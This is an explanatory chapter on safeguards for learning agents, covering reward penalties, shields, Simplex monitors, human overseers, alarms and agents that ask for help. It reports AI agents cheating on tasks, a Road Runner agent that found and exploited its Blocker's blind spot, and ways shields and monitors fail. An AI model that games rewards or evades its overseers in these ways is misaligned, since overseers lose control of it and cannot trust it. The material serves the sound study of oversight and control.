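The first two rows support the case for a better score. The Air Force already had a written 500-foot rule before the AlphaDogfight final, and the agents learned to stay above the altitude limit, which suggests that they could have learned to keep their distance too. Near misses are also much easier to learn from than rare disasters. Heron's agent flew head-on at its opponents in every fight, so a penalty for passing too close would have affected its training immediately, even without a collision.

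Choosing the size of the penalty is harder. In the example of two F-16s flying at each other, the close pass earned 0.27 points of damage. A penalty of 0.1 would still leave the agent 0.17 points better off, so it would keep making the pass. The right penalty also depends on how the aircraft will be used. Peter Singer, a military analyst, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI aircraft could be useful as sacrifices that draw fire away from human pilots. A collision that destroys one of those is far less serious than one that kills a crew, so a penalty that suits one kind of aircraft could be badly wrong for the other.

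Additional rewards and penalties can also have side effects. DeMay and colleagues warn that rewards based on expert knowledge often encourage unintended behaviour and can stop an agent from finding the best strategy. To deal with this, Lockheed Martin's team had experts, including a former pilot, watch recordings of the fights, and changed the rewards until the behaviour looked right. That works well in a simulator, where the team can see a bad tactic and train the agent again. But it depends on a person noticing the problem, and in a real aircraft they might not notice it until a crash.

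There is no complete list of the kinds of cheating a score should penalize. Phan and colleagues point out that people don't normally spell out every dishonest way to do a job. They tried adding a short instruction, either to do the work independently or simply not to cheat. This often reduced cheating substantially but didn't eliminate it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. The results show that telling an agent what to avoid may not be enough to make it comply, but they don't show that better training would fail, because an instruction in a prompt is different from a penalty in training.

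An external check can enforce a limit without giving it a value in the score. If the check blocks every pass closer than 500 feet, the agent can't accept a near miss to gain 0.27 points of damage. But an automatic check, like a score, can miss a limit that nobody thought of. The X-62A's safety pilots could also disengage the AI for a reason nobody had written down, if they noticed the danger in time.

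## Automatic safeguards that can overrule the player

An automatic safeguard sits outside the learned policy and can change what the system does without waiting for a person. Anyone designing one has to settle four parts:

- what it observes, such as sensor readings, the state of a game or the action that the policy proposes
- its trigger, the condition that brings it into play
- its authority, meaning whether it can only delay an action or can also block or replace it
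- its fallback, the action or controller that takes over after an override

When the X-62A neared a flight limit, its runtime monitor replaced the pilot's command with an adjusted version.

One weak part can make a safeguard fail. In KataGo's passing rule, the weak part was the fallback, because in a seki every move the program could still make was worse than passing.

### When to step in

Overriding a policy costs something even when it works, such as a late delivery or a lost point. Suppose an action would cause harm with probability $p$, the harm would cost $L$, and overriding the action costs $C$. On average, it pays to intervene when

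$$pL > C$$

so the break-even probability is $C/L$.

Suppose a delivery drone is about to land beside a parked car. Aborting the landing costs \$20 in time and battery, and hitting the car would cost \$10,000. Aborting is worthwhile when the chance of a collision is above 20/10,000, or 1 in 500. At that level of risk, 499 of every 500 aborted landings would have gone well, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't mean the trigger is too sensitive.

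The rule assumes that the fallback is harmless. If the fallback causes the same harm with probability $q$, the condition becomes $(p-q)L > C$. Suppose the drone has a 0.25% chance of hitting the car if it lands and a 0.1% chance if it climbs away in gusty wind. Aborting reduces expected damage by \$15 but costs \$20, so the drone should land.

The hardest number to estimate is $p$. A safeguard that takes $p$ from the policy's own forecast will share the policy's mistakes. KataGo's forecast, for instance, gave almost no warning of the ring attack.

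Designers may also refuse to assign a numerical value to some losses, such as a death. They can instead set a maximum acceptable probability of harm, or block every action that could lead to it.

### Testing a trigger by switching it off

AlphaGo Zero's rule for resigning hopeless games was a small safeguard of this kind. When the program's forecast of winning fell below a threshold, the rule ended the game and recorded a loss. A mistaken resignation can't be undone, so it loses a game that the program could have won.

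DeepMind switched off the resignation rule in 10% of the self-play games and let them run to the end, so that its engineers could count how often the side that would have resigned went on to win. The training software automatically adjusted the rule's threshold to keep such mistakes below 5%.

Each round of training had 25,000 games, so about 2,500 of them ran to the end. If the rule would have stopped 2,000 of those and its true error rate was 5%, the estimated rate would typically be off by about half a percentage point.

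Chess programs use the same test. In the experiments behind *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), 20% of the games ran to the end, and in the rest a side resigned once its expected score was 5% or less. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) also describes playing 20% of games to the end, with a stricter target of 2.5% that counts lost draws as well as lost wins.

The test measures mistakes relative to a particular opponent. In self-play, a game counts as winnable if a copy of the program would have failed to win it. A stronger opponent might have won nearly all of those games.

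Testing a safeguard by switching it off also depends on mistakes doing little harm. Playing out a lost game of Go wastes some computing time, but no airline would switch off a collision alarm on one flight in ten to see which warnings mattered. Engineers can run that test in a simulator, though the results are only as good as the simulation.

### How a shield works

A shield is a safeguard that engineers compute from a model of the environment. It allows only actions that leave the system able to stay safe, whatever happens next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from software verification to systems that learn by trial and error.

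A small grid shows how the method works. A warehouse robot starts on B1 and has to reach A4, moving one square up, down, left or right at a time. On ice, it may slide one square to the right instead of going where it chose.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | floor | floor | floor | goal |
| **B** | start | ice | ice | pit |

1. Write a model. It lists the squares and where each action can lead. For the icy squares it lists both outcomes, without their probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues call this an abstraction, because it leaves out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the robot's load.
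2. Write the safety rule. Here it is "never enter B4". A rule can also cover a sequence of events, such as "once the valve opens, keep it open for three seconds".
3. Turn the two into a game. One player, the system, chooses the robot's actions. The other, the environment, chooses among the outcomes that the model allows. The environment wins if the robot ever breaks the rule.
4. Find the safe squares. Start with every square except the pit, then remove any square from which the environment can force the robot onto a removed one. Every action on B3 can end in the pit, so remove B3. Every action on B2 can then end on B3, so remove B2 as well. The robot can always stay safe on the five that remain.
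5. Permit only the actions that are certain to lead to a safe square. On B1 the robot can go up but not right. On A2, A3 and A4 it can't go down.

In symbols, if $W$ is the set of safe states, the shield permits action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$\text{next}(s,a) \subseteq W$$

where $\text{next}(s,a)$ contains every state that the model allows after that action. The shield therefore blocks the move from B1 to B2, even though B2 isn't dangerous in itself and the pit is two squares further on. By the time the robot is on the ice, it may be too late to act.

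Alshiekh and colleagues give an example in which the same reasoning produces less obvious limits. A tank holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow could add 6 litres if nothing drains. The learned controller can still find the level at which the heater uses least energy.

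Engineers can place a shield before the policy, where it gives the policy a list of permitted actions, or after the policy, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it only if that action is unsafe. The second placement also works for a policy that has already finished training. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

### Testing shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on four kinds of task.

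| Task | Safety rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 and a 15×9 grid | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent; on the smaller grid, don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | Only programs without a shield had negative rewards |
| Simulated car driving round a block | Don't hit a wall | The car with a shield never crashed; the other was still crashing at the end of training |
| The Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers | No violations, and about the same score |
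| The water tank | Don't overflow or run dry; keep each valve setting for three seconds | Found the best policy sooner |

Programs with shields also often learned faster, because they spent less practice on failures. But the results depended on the setup. On the larger grid, the only program that found the best route ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty when the shield overruled it.

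These were favourable conditions. The grid shields used exact models. In Seaquest, the policy learned from images of the screen, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on instruments that can fail.

The tasks were also small enough to analyse completely. The game for the water tank has 602 states, and computing its shield took less than a second. Go has a perfect model, but a shield enforcing a rule such as "never lose a large group" would require solving a large part of the game to find the safe positions. A shield based on a simplified model that had to allow for every capture might block nearly every move.

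### Exactly what a shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the rule, however bad its policy is, and that the shield always leaves at least one action open. The proof depends on several conditions:

- The real environment does only things that the model allows.
- The system starts in a safe state.
- The shield receives correct observations.
- The shield is active at every step, and the system carries out the action it permits.

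The shield provably interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then lead to a violation.

If the environment does something the model excludes, the calculation counts this as a win for the system. In the grid model, the robot cannot slide down from the A squares. If a real robot slid from A4 into the pit, the proof would still be correct, but it would not cover that case.

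A shield also promises nothing beyond its rule. The warehouse robot could move back and forth between A1 and A2 forever without breaking it.

### A simple controller in reserve

An older design called Simplex combines a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor checks whether its next action would take the machine outside the region where the simple controller can keep it safe. If so, the simple controller takes over. Aerospace engineers call this general approach runtime assurance.

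The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the proof covers only the simple controller and the switch. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a shield interferes less than Simplex, because it lets the policy choose any safe action instead of replacing an unsafe action with a particular safe one.

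Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give an example that follows the Simplex pattern. A learned driver runs a train and tries to save time and energy while keeping passengers comfortable. The train must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The driver can either brake, slowing the train at a rate $B$, or accelerate at a rate $A$, and may not get another decision for up to $T$ seconds. At position $x$ and speed $v$, the monitor allows acceleration only if

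$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \leq e$$

The second and third terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating for $T$ seconds. The last term is the distance it then needs to stop.

Suppose a train is moving at 20 metres per second, with $A = 0.5$, $B = 1$ and $T = 1$. If it accelerated for one second, it would travel 20.25 metres and reach 20.5 metres per second. It would then need about 210 metres to stop. The monitor therefore allows acceleration only when at least 230.4 metres remain; otherwise, the train brakes.

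The train can't pass $e$ if it starts with enough room to stop, the brakes deliver $B$, and each decision comes within $T$ seconds. This guarantee holds for any learned driver, including one that always tries to accelerate.

The main requirement is a safe fallback. Braking works well for a train, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an emergency stop in heavy traffic can cause a rear-end crash. In such cases engineers need a fallback that can keep operating, which is harder to make simple.

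### Learned desires and fixed limits

A developer can also divide the driving task so that the learned part never controls the vehicle directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed this for self-driving cars. The learned part produces what they call desires:

- a target speed
- a position across the road, in steps of half a lane
- a label for each nearby car, which can be to give way to it, to go ahead of it or to keep clear of it

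A planner that doesn't learn turns these into a path of ten positions, 0.1 seconds apart. It adds up the penalties for departing from each desire and chooses the path with the lowest total. If the label for a car is "give way", for instance, there is a penalty for reaching the point where the two cars' paths cross less than 0.5 seconds after the other car. Arriving 0.2 seconds before the other car would add a penalty of 0.7.

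The planner rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where it predicts another car will be at about the same time, however well that path scores otherwise. Even if a badly trained policy selected top speed and priority over every other car, the planner would still choose among the paths that meet these limits. This safeguard needs no trigger, because the planner produces every movement of the car.

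Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the design on a double merge, in which cars arrive from two roads and some from each road have to cross to the other side. The learned part could aim for the line between two lanes to push its way in, or give up and stay where it was. It first imitated human drivers and then practised in a simulator against other learning cars.

The paper describes its result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software. It reports no accident rate, so the case for the design rests on the design's logic.

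This logic has a gap because the paths last only one second, while a car travelling at 16 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 2.7 seconds to stop. A path could meet every stated limit and still end too close to stopped traffic for the car to avoid it. A shield prevents this by ruling out states from which a crash is unavoidable, and the planner would need a similar limit on where its paths may end. The planner also has to predict the other cars correctly.

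### Who writes the rule

The most basic objection to automatic safeguards is that the person writing the rule can overlook a danger. The near misses in simulated air combat were easy to anticipate, but other harms aren't. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child asking a chatbot for help heating food. Advice to put it in a bowl seems harmless until the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Bajcsy and Fisac doubt that anyone could list all such dangers in advance.

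A safety rule can be far simpler than the policy it limits. The water tank needed only four conditions, and none of them involved energy use, which was the difficult part of the problem. In Seaquest, there were two safety rules about surfacing, while the policy needed a neural network to play the game.

That holds for physical limits, which engineers can often measure, but not for rules like "don't mislead the user" or "don't cheat". For harms that are easier to recognise than to define, developers can train a network to imitate a person who blocks bad actions, but they then lose the proof.

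Rules can also change after training. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that works with a trained policy and adapts when a user adds a rule or part of the machine stops working. The shield needs a map of which states each action can lead to, but not the probability of reaching each one.

This shield also enforces goals, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station, so a robot can't satisfy it merely by avoiding danger. The policy gives each action a probability, and the shield raises the probability of actions that make progress towards the goal. A setting controls how strongly it does this. An operator could keep the setting low during normal work and raise it when the battery is nearly empty.

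Anand and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a grid, where a user could add walls and goals while the robot was moving. Someone still had to notice a missing rule and add it.

### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee fails if the environment does something outside the model, so engineers usually make the model pessimistic. Bajcsy and Fisac describe how engineers specify the conditions under which a system should be safe, which for aircraft collision avoidance include how hard each aircraft can accelerate and turn. People's behaviour is harder to bound. Assuming the worst case is safest, but it often makes the machine too cautious even in ordinary encounters.

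Measurements can make a shield less pessimistic. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield for cases where the probability of each outcome is unknown. They try each action many times and calculate a range that probably contains the true probability of each outcome. The shield then assumes the worst values within those ranges.

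Suppose the warehouse robot tries an icy square 1,000 times and never slides. A shield that used the observed frequency would treat the ice as safe. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, with 95% confidence for this one probability, would allow for up to about a 0.37% chance of sliding. With 99.9999% confidence, the robot would need about four times as many trials to reach the same limit.

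Their shield also keeps a budget for the probability of breaking the rule. If the limit is 1%, a policy that uses some of that risk early has less left for later. The true probability is guaranteed to stay within the limit as long as all the measured ranges are right. They chose a 95% confidence level, which leaves up to a 5% chance that a range is wrong and the guarantee doesn't apply.

In simulated tasks that included a version of Pacman, a simple shield based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when data were scarce. A robust shield stayed within the limit but earned less until it had more data. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build a robust shield. Each safety measurement came from only 15 games in each of three training runs, so the proof that the robust shield stays within the limit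 is stronger evidence than the tests.

No number of trials can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible, so the method has to assume either a list of the possible outcomes or a minimum probability for any outcome that can happen. A very rare hazard that nobody listed could violate both assumptions.

Feng and colleagues describe a monitor that uses measurements taken while the system runs. In their train example, the brakes may be weaker than the command suggests, and a slope may push the train forwards. The monitor starts with cautious limits for both effects and tightens them as it measures how the train responds.

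Suppose a train is commanded to brake at 1 metre per second squared. At first, the engineers know only that the brakes deliver at least 70% of this and that the slope takes away at most 0.1. The train will therefore slow by at least 0.6 metres per second squared, so from 20 metres per second it has to allow 333 metres to stop. If measurements show that the brakes deliver at least 95% and the slope takes away at most 0.02, the minimum rises to 0.93 and the train can allow 215 metres.

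The proofs cover continuous motion, so engineers don't have to divide the track into squares. They require that better knowledge never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Because they allow for measurement noise, the guarantee is probabilistic. This version treats braking strength as fixed, so if rain made the rails slippery after the measurements, the monitor could let the train go too fast. Another version lets the slope vary along the track, provided it changes no faster than a known rate.

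### What caution costs

A shield that blocks every move that could go wrong can be too cautious. Suppose a parcel worth one point lies on B2 in the warehouse grid, and the ice makes the robot slide only once in 1,000 moves. If the robot always tries to step up off the ice, it falls into the pit only if it slides on B2 and again on B3, which happens once in a million visits. The shield would still always stop it from collecting the parcel. By the break-even rule, blocking the robot is right only if a fall loses more than a million points.

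Könighofer and colleagues use a shield that allows small risks. They tested it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to cut the other off. Each time the snake enters a corridor, the shield calculates the collision risk of each direction available at the next crossing. The calculation looks 15 steps ahead and assumes that the snake will choose as safely as possible after that.

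The designer can set the shield to block any choice whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, such as 1%. If every choice exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the safest. The limit can instead be relative to the safest choice. If the safest corridor has a 1% risk and the designer accepts up to twice that risk, the shield would allow a corridor with a 1.5% risk and block one with a 4% risk.

A simple learning program won 96 of 100 games with the shield, compared with 54 for a program that trained and played without it. Playing safely usually also helps a program win this game, because a collision ends it.

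However, programs with a limit of 1% did slightly worse in training than some with a limit of 50%. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

The safety calculation also takes time. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took under a second, but 20 steps could take about three seconds, and the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the system can wait if the answer is late, which rules out many fast vehicles. Computing the shield in advance would avoid the delay, but this took about six hours in a similar game, even when looking only 10 steps ahead.

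The risk figures also depend on a model that gives the opponent's moves fixed probabilities. If an opponent set out to exploit the shield, as the attackers did with KataGo, the real risk could be much higher than the calculated one.

### Learners that depend on the shield

A program that trains behind a shield may never learn why the blocked actions are dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a snake that earned rewards for cutting off its opponent, which meant taking risks. They trained it in four ways, two of which included a 100-point penalty for each action the shield blocked. Each version then played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one.

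| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four programs did about equally well. When it was off, every program trained with a shield did worse than the one trained without it. A more cautious snake, which earned nothing for cutting off its opponent, showed the same general pattern.

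Penalties helped but didn't solve the problem. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the shield penalises an action several steps before any collision, so the program doesn't connect the penalty to the crash. An unprotected program crashes during training and learns directly from those crashes.

They keep the shield on whenever the program is in use. Alshiekh and colleagues reach the same conclusion for shields that correct a policy's choices, because the policy may still choose unsafe actions.

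This weakens the argument that two imperfect layers are safer than one. If a sensor fault disables the shield, the policy left in control may be worse than one trained without any protection. Developers can check for this in a simulator by switching the shield off in some games, as DeepMind did with resignation, and counting how many more the program loses.

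## People as the safeguard

People can catch dangers that the designers of an automatic safeguard overlooked. But they react slowly, and they may be much worse at the task than the machine they supervise.

### Four jobs for a person

"Human oversight" can mean any of four jobs, which fail in different ways.

| Job | When the person acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before every action | Enough time to judge each one |
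| Watching with the power to stop | On seeing something wrong | Constant attention and quick reactions |
| Answering requests for help | When the system or an alarm calls | Something that recognises the danger |
| Reviewing afterwards | Once the action has had its effect | Harm that someone can still repair, or a lesson for next time |

Human approval can become a formality. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes systems that include a person only to tick a box, with no real room for judgment.

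A person watching a system can prevent harm only if they understand the system and can react in time. A car's fuel injection changes far too quickly for a person to react, and a programmer watching an AI edit a large program may not know what each edit will do.

People who wait to be called in are out of the loop. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, warns that such people know less about what is happening and so take over badly.

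Reviewing a decision afterwards can't reverse a permanent loss, though it may prevent the next one. Manheim and Homewood add that further review can catch an error the first reviewer missed, but not one that nobody knows how to recognise.

### A person watching Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could keep a learning agent from ever causing a disaster, even at the start of its training. They also wanted the person to be able to leave eventually. The experiment had three stages:

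1. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame while an untrained agent played. The game ran slowly enough for that person to step in. If the agent chose a disastrous action, the person sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions from the screen image and the agent's chosen action. They set its threshold to try to catch every disaster, at the price of some false alarms.
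3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Losing a game of Atari harms nobody, so the researchers had to choose which outcomes would count as disasters.

| Game | Disaster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

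Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game. The protected agents still learned to play well, so the safeguard did little harm to performance in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate by a factor of 50, to 0.0001 per frame. That is still about 100 deaths in a million frames, which would be a poor record if the deaths were real.

### Penalties without blocking

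Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising disasters without blocking them. A person protected these agents at first, as before, but after that the agents could carry out a disastrous action and received a penalty for it. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain by causing a disaster.

These agents caused far fewer disasters than the ones with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a protected agent that had mastered Pong still attempted the forbidden move. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose its actions with some randomness.

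| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its top choice | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, so random choices can't be the main cause. Saunders and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites something a network learned earlier. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen stops receiving penalties for going there, and continued training gradually weakens this avoidance. The agent's probability of taking a disastrous action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

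This is another reason a larger penalty may not be enough, since the agent had already experienced many disasters and still forgot them.

The Blocker was a separate network that the researchers didn't retrain as the agent learned, so it couldn't forget in this way. In Pong it also protected agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

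### An agent that found the Blocker's mistakes

The game Road Runner has a loophole that lets a player repeat part of the first level by dying at the right moment. An unskilled agent can score more there than on the second level, so it has an incentive to die if its only goal is points.

An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and deaths stayed rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent found another way to do it, running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The Blocker had probably been trained on few examples from that part of the screen. It didn't prevent these deaths, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no protection.

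The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Researchers had to train an attacker to find KataGo's blind spots in Go, but the Road Runner agent found the Blocker's blind spot just by looking for more points. The Blocker was repaired quickly, but only after the deaths. Any learned safeguard that stands between an agent and a reward has the same serious problem, because over millions of frames of ordinary practice the agent is in effect searching for the safeguard's errors.

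### Disasters that someone can stop at the last moment

Saunders and colleagues chose disasters that a player can avoid just before they happen, which they call locally avoidable. In Pong, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point is different, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

The person therefore only had to recognise an imminent disaster and press a safe button, which takes no skill at the game. To prevent a lost point, the person would have to see the mistake when the agent made it, which would require playing about as well as the agent. This greatly limits what the experiment shows. Saunders and colleagues note that driving includes both accidents that are easy to recognise in time and accidents that take skill to foresee.

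An overseer doesn't need perfect judgment, though. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) considers a person whose estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most $\beta$. If the person blocks every action they rate more than $2\beta$ below the one they rate highest, they never block the best action, and no action they permit is more than $4\beta$ worse than the best.

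Suppose the person's estimates are always within $\beta = 5$ points of the truth, and they block any action they rate more than 10 points below their favourite. The best action always stays available, because even if they underrate it by 5 points and overrate their favourite by 5, the gap is only 10. A bad action can get through if they overrate it, but it can lose at most $4\beta = 20$ points. Several such actions in a row could lose more, and the rule protects against a disaster only if the disaster loses much more than 20 points.

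### How much human time it takes

The Blocker needs examples of disasters, and the person has to watch the agent until it has attempted enough of them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes over each observation, $\rho$ (rho) is the number of observations for each one that shows an attempted disaster, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of disasters that the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

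The untrained agent kept heading for the bottom of the screen, so it gave plenty of examples. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. The person's job takes longer with a safer agent because examples are rarer. Teaching the Blocker one very simple idea, starting with an agent like that, would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

Harder games take even longer to oversee. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing this would take a year or more of human time. At the speed of the Pong overseer, it would take about two and a half years of continuous watching.

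They suggest several ways to reduce the human oversight needed, such as having the agent seek out disasters early, while a person is there to block them. Another is to call the person only when the agent nears a danger or enters an unfamiliar area. The system that decides when to call must then catch every new kind of disaster, or block the action until someone can look at it.

### Agents that ask for help

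One way to call the person less often is to have the agent ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out mathematically when this can be safe. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps without a disaster is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

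where $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $y_t$ is the action, and $\mu_t$ is the chance that this action avoids a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A product is much less forgiving than an average, because a single step with a 50% risk halves it, however safe the other steps are.

The agent never observes these chances, and it learns only from the mentor's answers. The result needs three main assumptions:

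- The mentor follows a consistent rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples.
- Similar situations call for similar actions. An action that the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a very similar one.
- The agent can measure how close a new situation is to the ones it has asked about.

The agent keeps a set of candidate rules and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers, which makes mistakes rare. In each situation it picks a rule, favouring the heavily weighted ones, and checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar one. If not, it asks the mentor. This check limits the harm from each mistake. The agent also sometimes asks at random to keep learning.

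Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that as the number of steps grows, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. If the mentor is careless, the agent may be too.

They also prove that this is impossible without the first assumption. Imagine a road with 10,000 stretches, each with its own safe side, left or right. Knowing the safe side of one stretch reveals nothing about the others. Over a million steps, an agent that asks only a few hundred questions must guess on nearly every stretch, so it is on the wrong side about half the time. If each step on the wrong side carries an average disaster risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent has about a 1 in 270,000 chance of avoiding disaster. A mentor who knows the road would be perfectly safe.

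A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), extends the result to agents that must also earn a reward when some mistakes are permanent. The paper considers a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying has no way to know which to choose, but a mentor can tell it with one answer.

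They acknowledge that the method isn't ready for practical use. The number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the AI would ask a question on about 3% of steps with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. An initial set of recorded examples would reduce the number of questions.

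The method also needs a near-perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The agent's own confidence would be a poor substitute, since KataGo's forecast was unreliable in the ring attacks.

Practical agents can learn to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded agents for asking a person when a task was unclear. On new tasks, a larger share of their questions were necessary, and they less often failed to ask when they needed to. Agents trained only on database queries also improved at software engineering, and vice versa. But these tasks tested whether agents noticed unclear instructions, which is easier than noticing an unfamiliar danger.

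### Ten thousand alarms

An alarm can alert the person instead. Suppose a system takes a million actions, 100 of which would be disastrous. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of the disastrous actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Actions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Disastrous | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 102. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

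$$\frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of actions that are disastrous, $h$ is the share of disasters that the detector catches and $f$ is the false alarm rate. When disasters are rare, $f$ matters far more than $h$. Catching all 100 disasters would hardly change the result, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real.

The alarm is still useful. If each check takes a minute, 10,098 alarms take about 168 hours, or four working weeks, while checking all million actions would take about eight years of full-time work. The danger is that the reviewer's attention will lapse over those four weeks, when roughly 99 in every 100 checks find nothing wrong.

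Laboratory experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

If the reviewer missed real alarms at that rate, about 30 of the 99 would get through, plus the one the detector missed. With the 7% miss rate, the total would be about 8. The comparison is rough, because reviewing a machine's action isn't the same as searching a picture, but it shows how a safeguard could miss nearly a third of cases even if its detector missed only 1%.

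Some of those misses probably came from hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that corrections didn't solve the problem in harder images that resembled luggage X-rays. An undo button is easy to add, so a review system should have one, along with other precautions.

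When stopping does little harm, the alarm could also block the action until a person reviews it and decides whether to release it, with no deadline set by the machine. If 1 alarm in 102 is real, blocking is worthwhile if a disaster would do more than about 102 times as much harm as a needless stop.

### Can a weaker player help a stronger one?

Game-playing AIs are now much stronger players than the people who might supervise them. Whether a supervisor helps depends on what they do when they disagree with the AI.

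Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer corrects 6 of the mistakes but also replaces 2% of the 990 good decisions, about 20, with worse ones. There are now about 24 mistakes instead of 10, even though the reviewer accepted 98% of the good decisions.

Now suppose the reviewer can only stop an action, and the fallback is safe but slow. The program loses 1 point for each stop and 100 for each of its mistakes that goes ahead. Without the reviewer, it loses 1,000 points to mistakes. With the reviewer, it loses 400 points to the 4 remaining mistakes and 26 to the 26 stops, or 426 in total. So a reviewer who would make the results worse by choosing moves can improve them by only stopping moves. This is also why the overseers in the Atari experiment didn't need to play well.

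In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, described two events in which people played with the help of computers. In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers, two American amateurs using three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their computers, and concluded that a weak player with a good process for using a computer could beat a strong player with a worse one.

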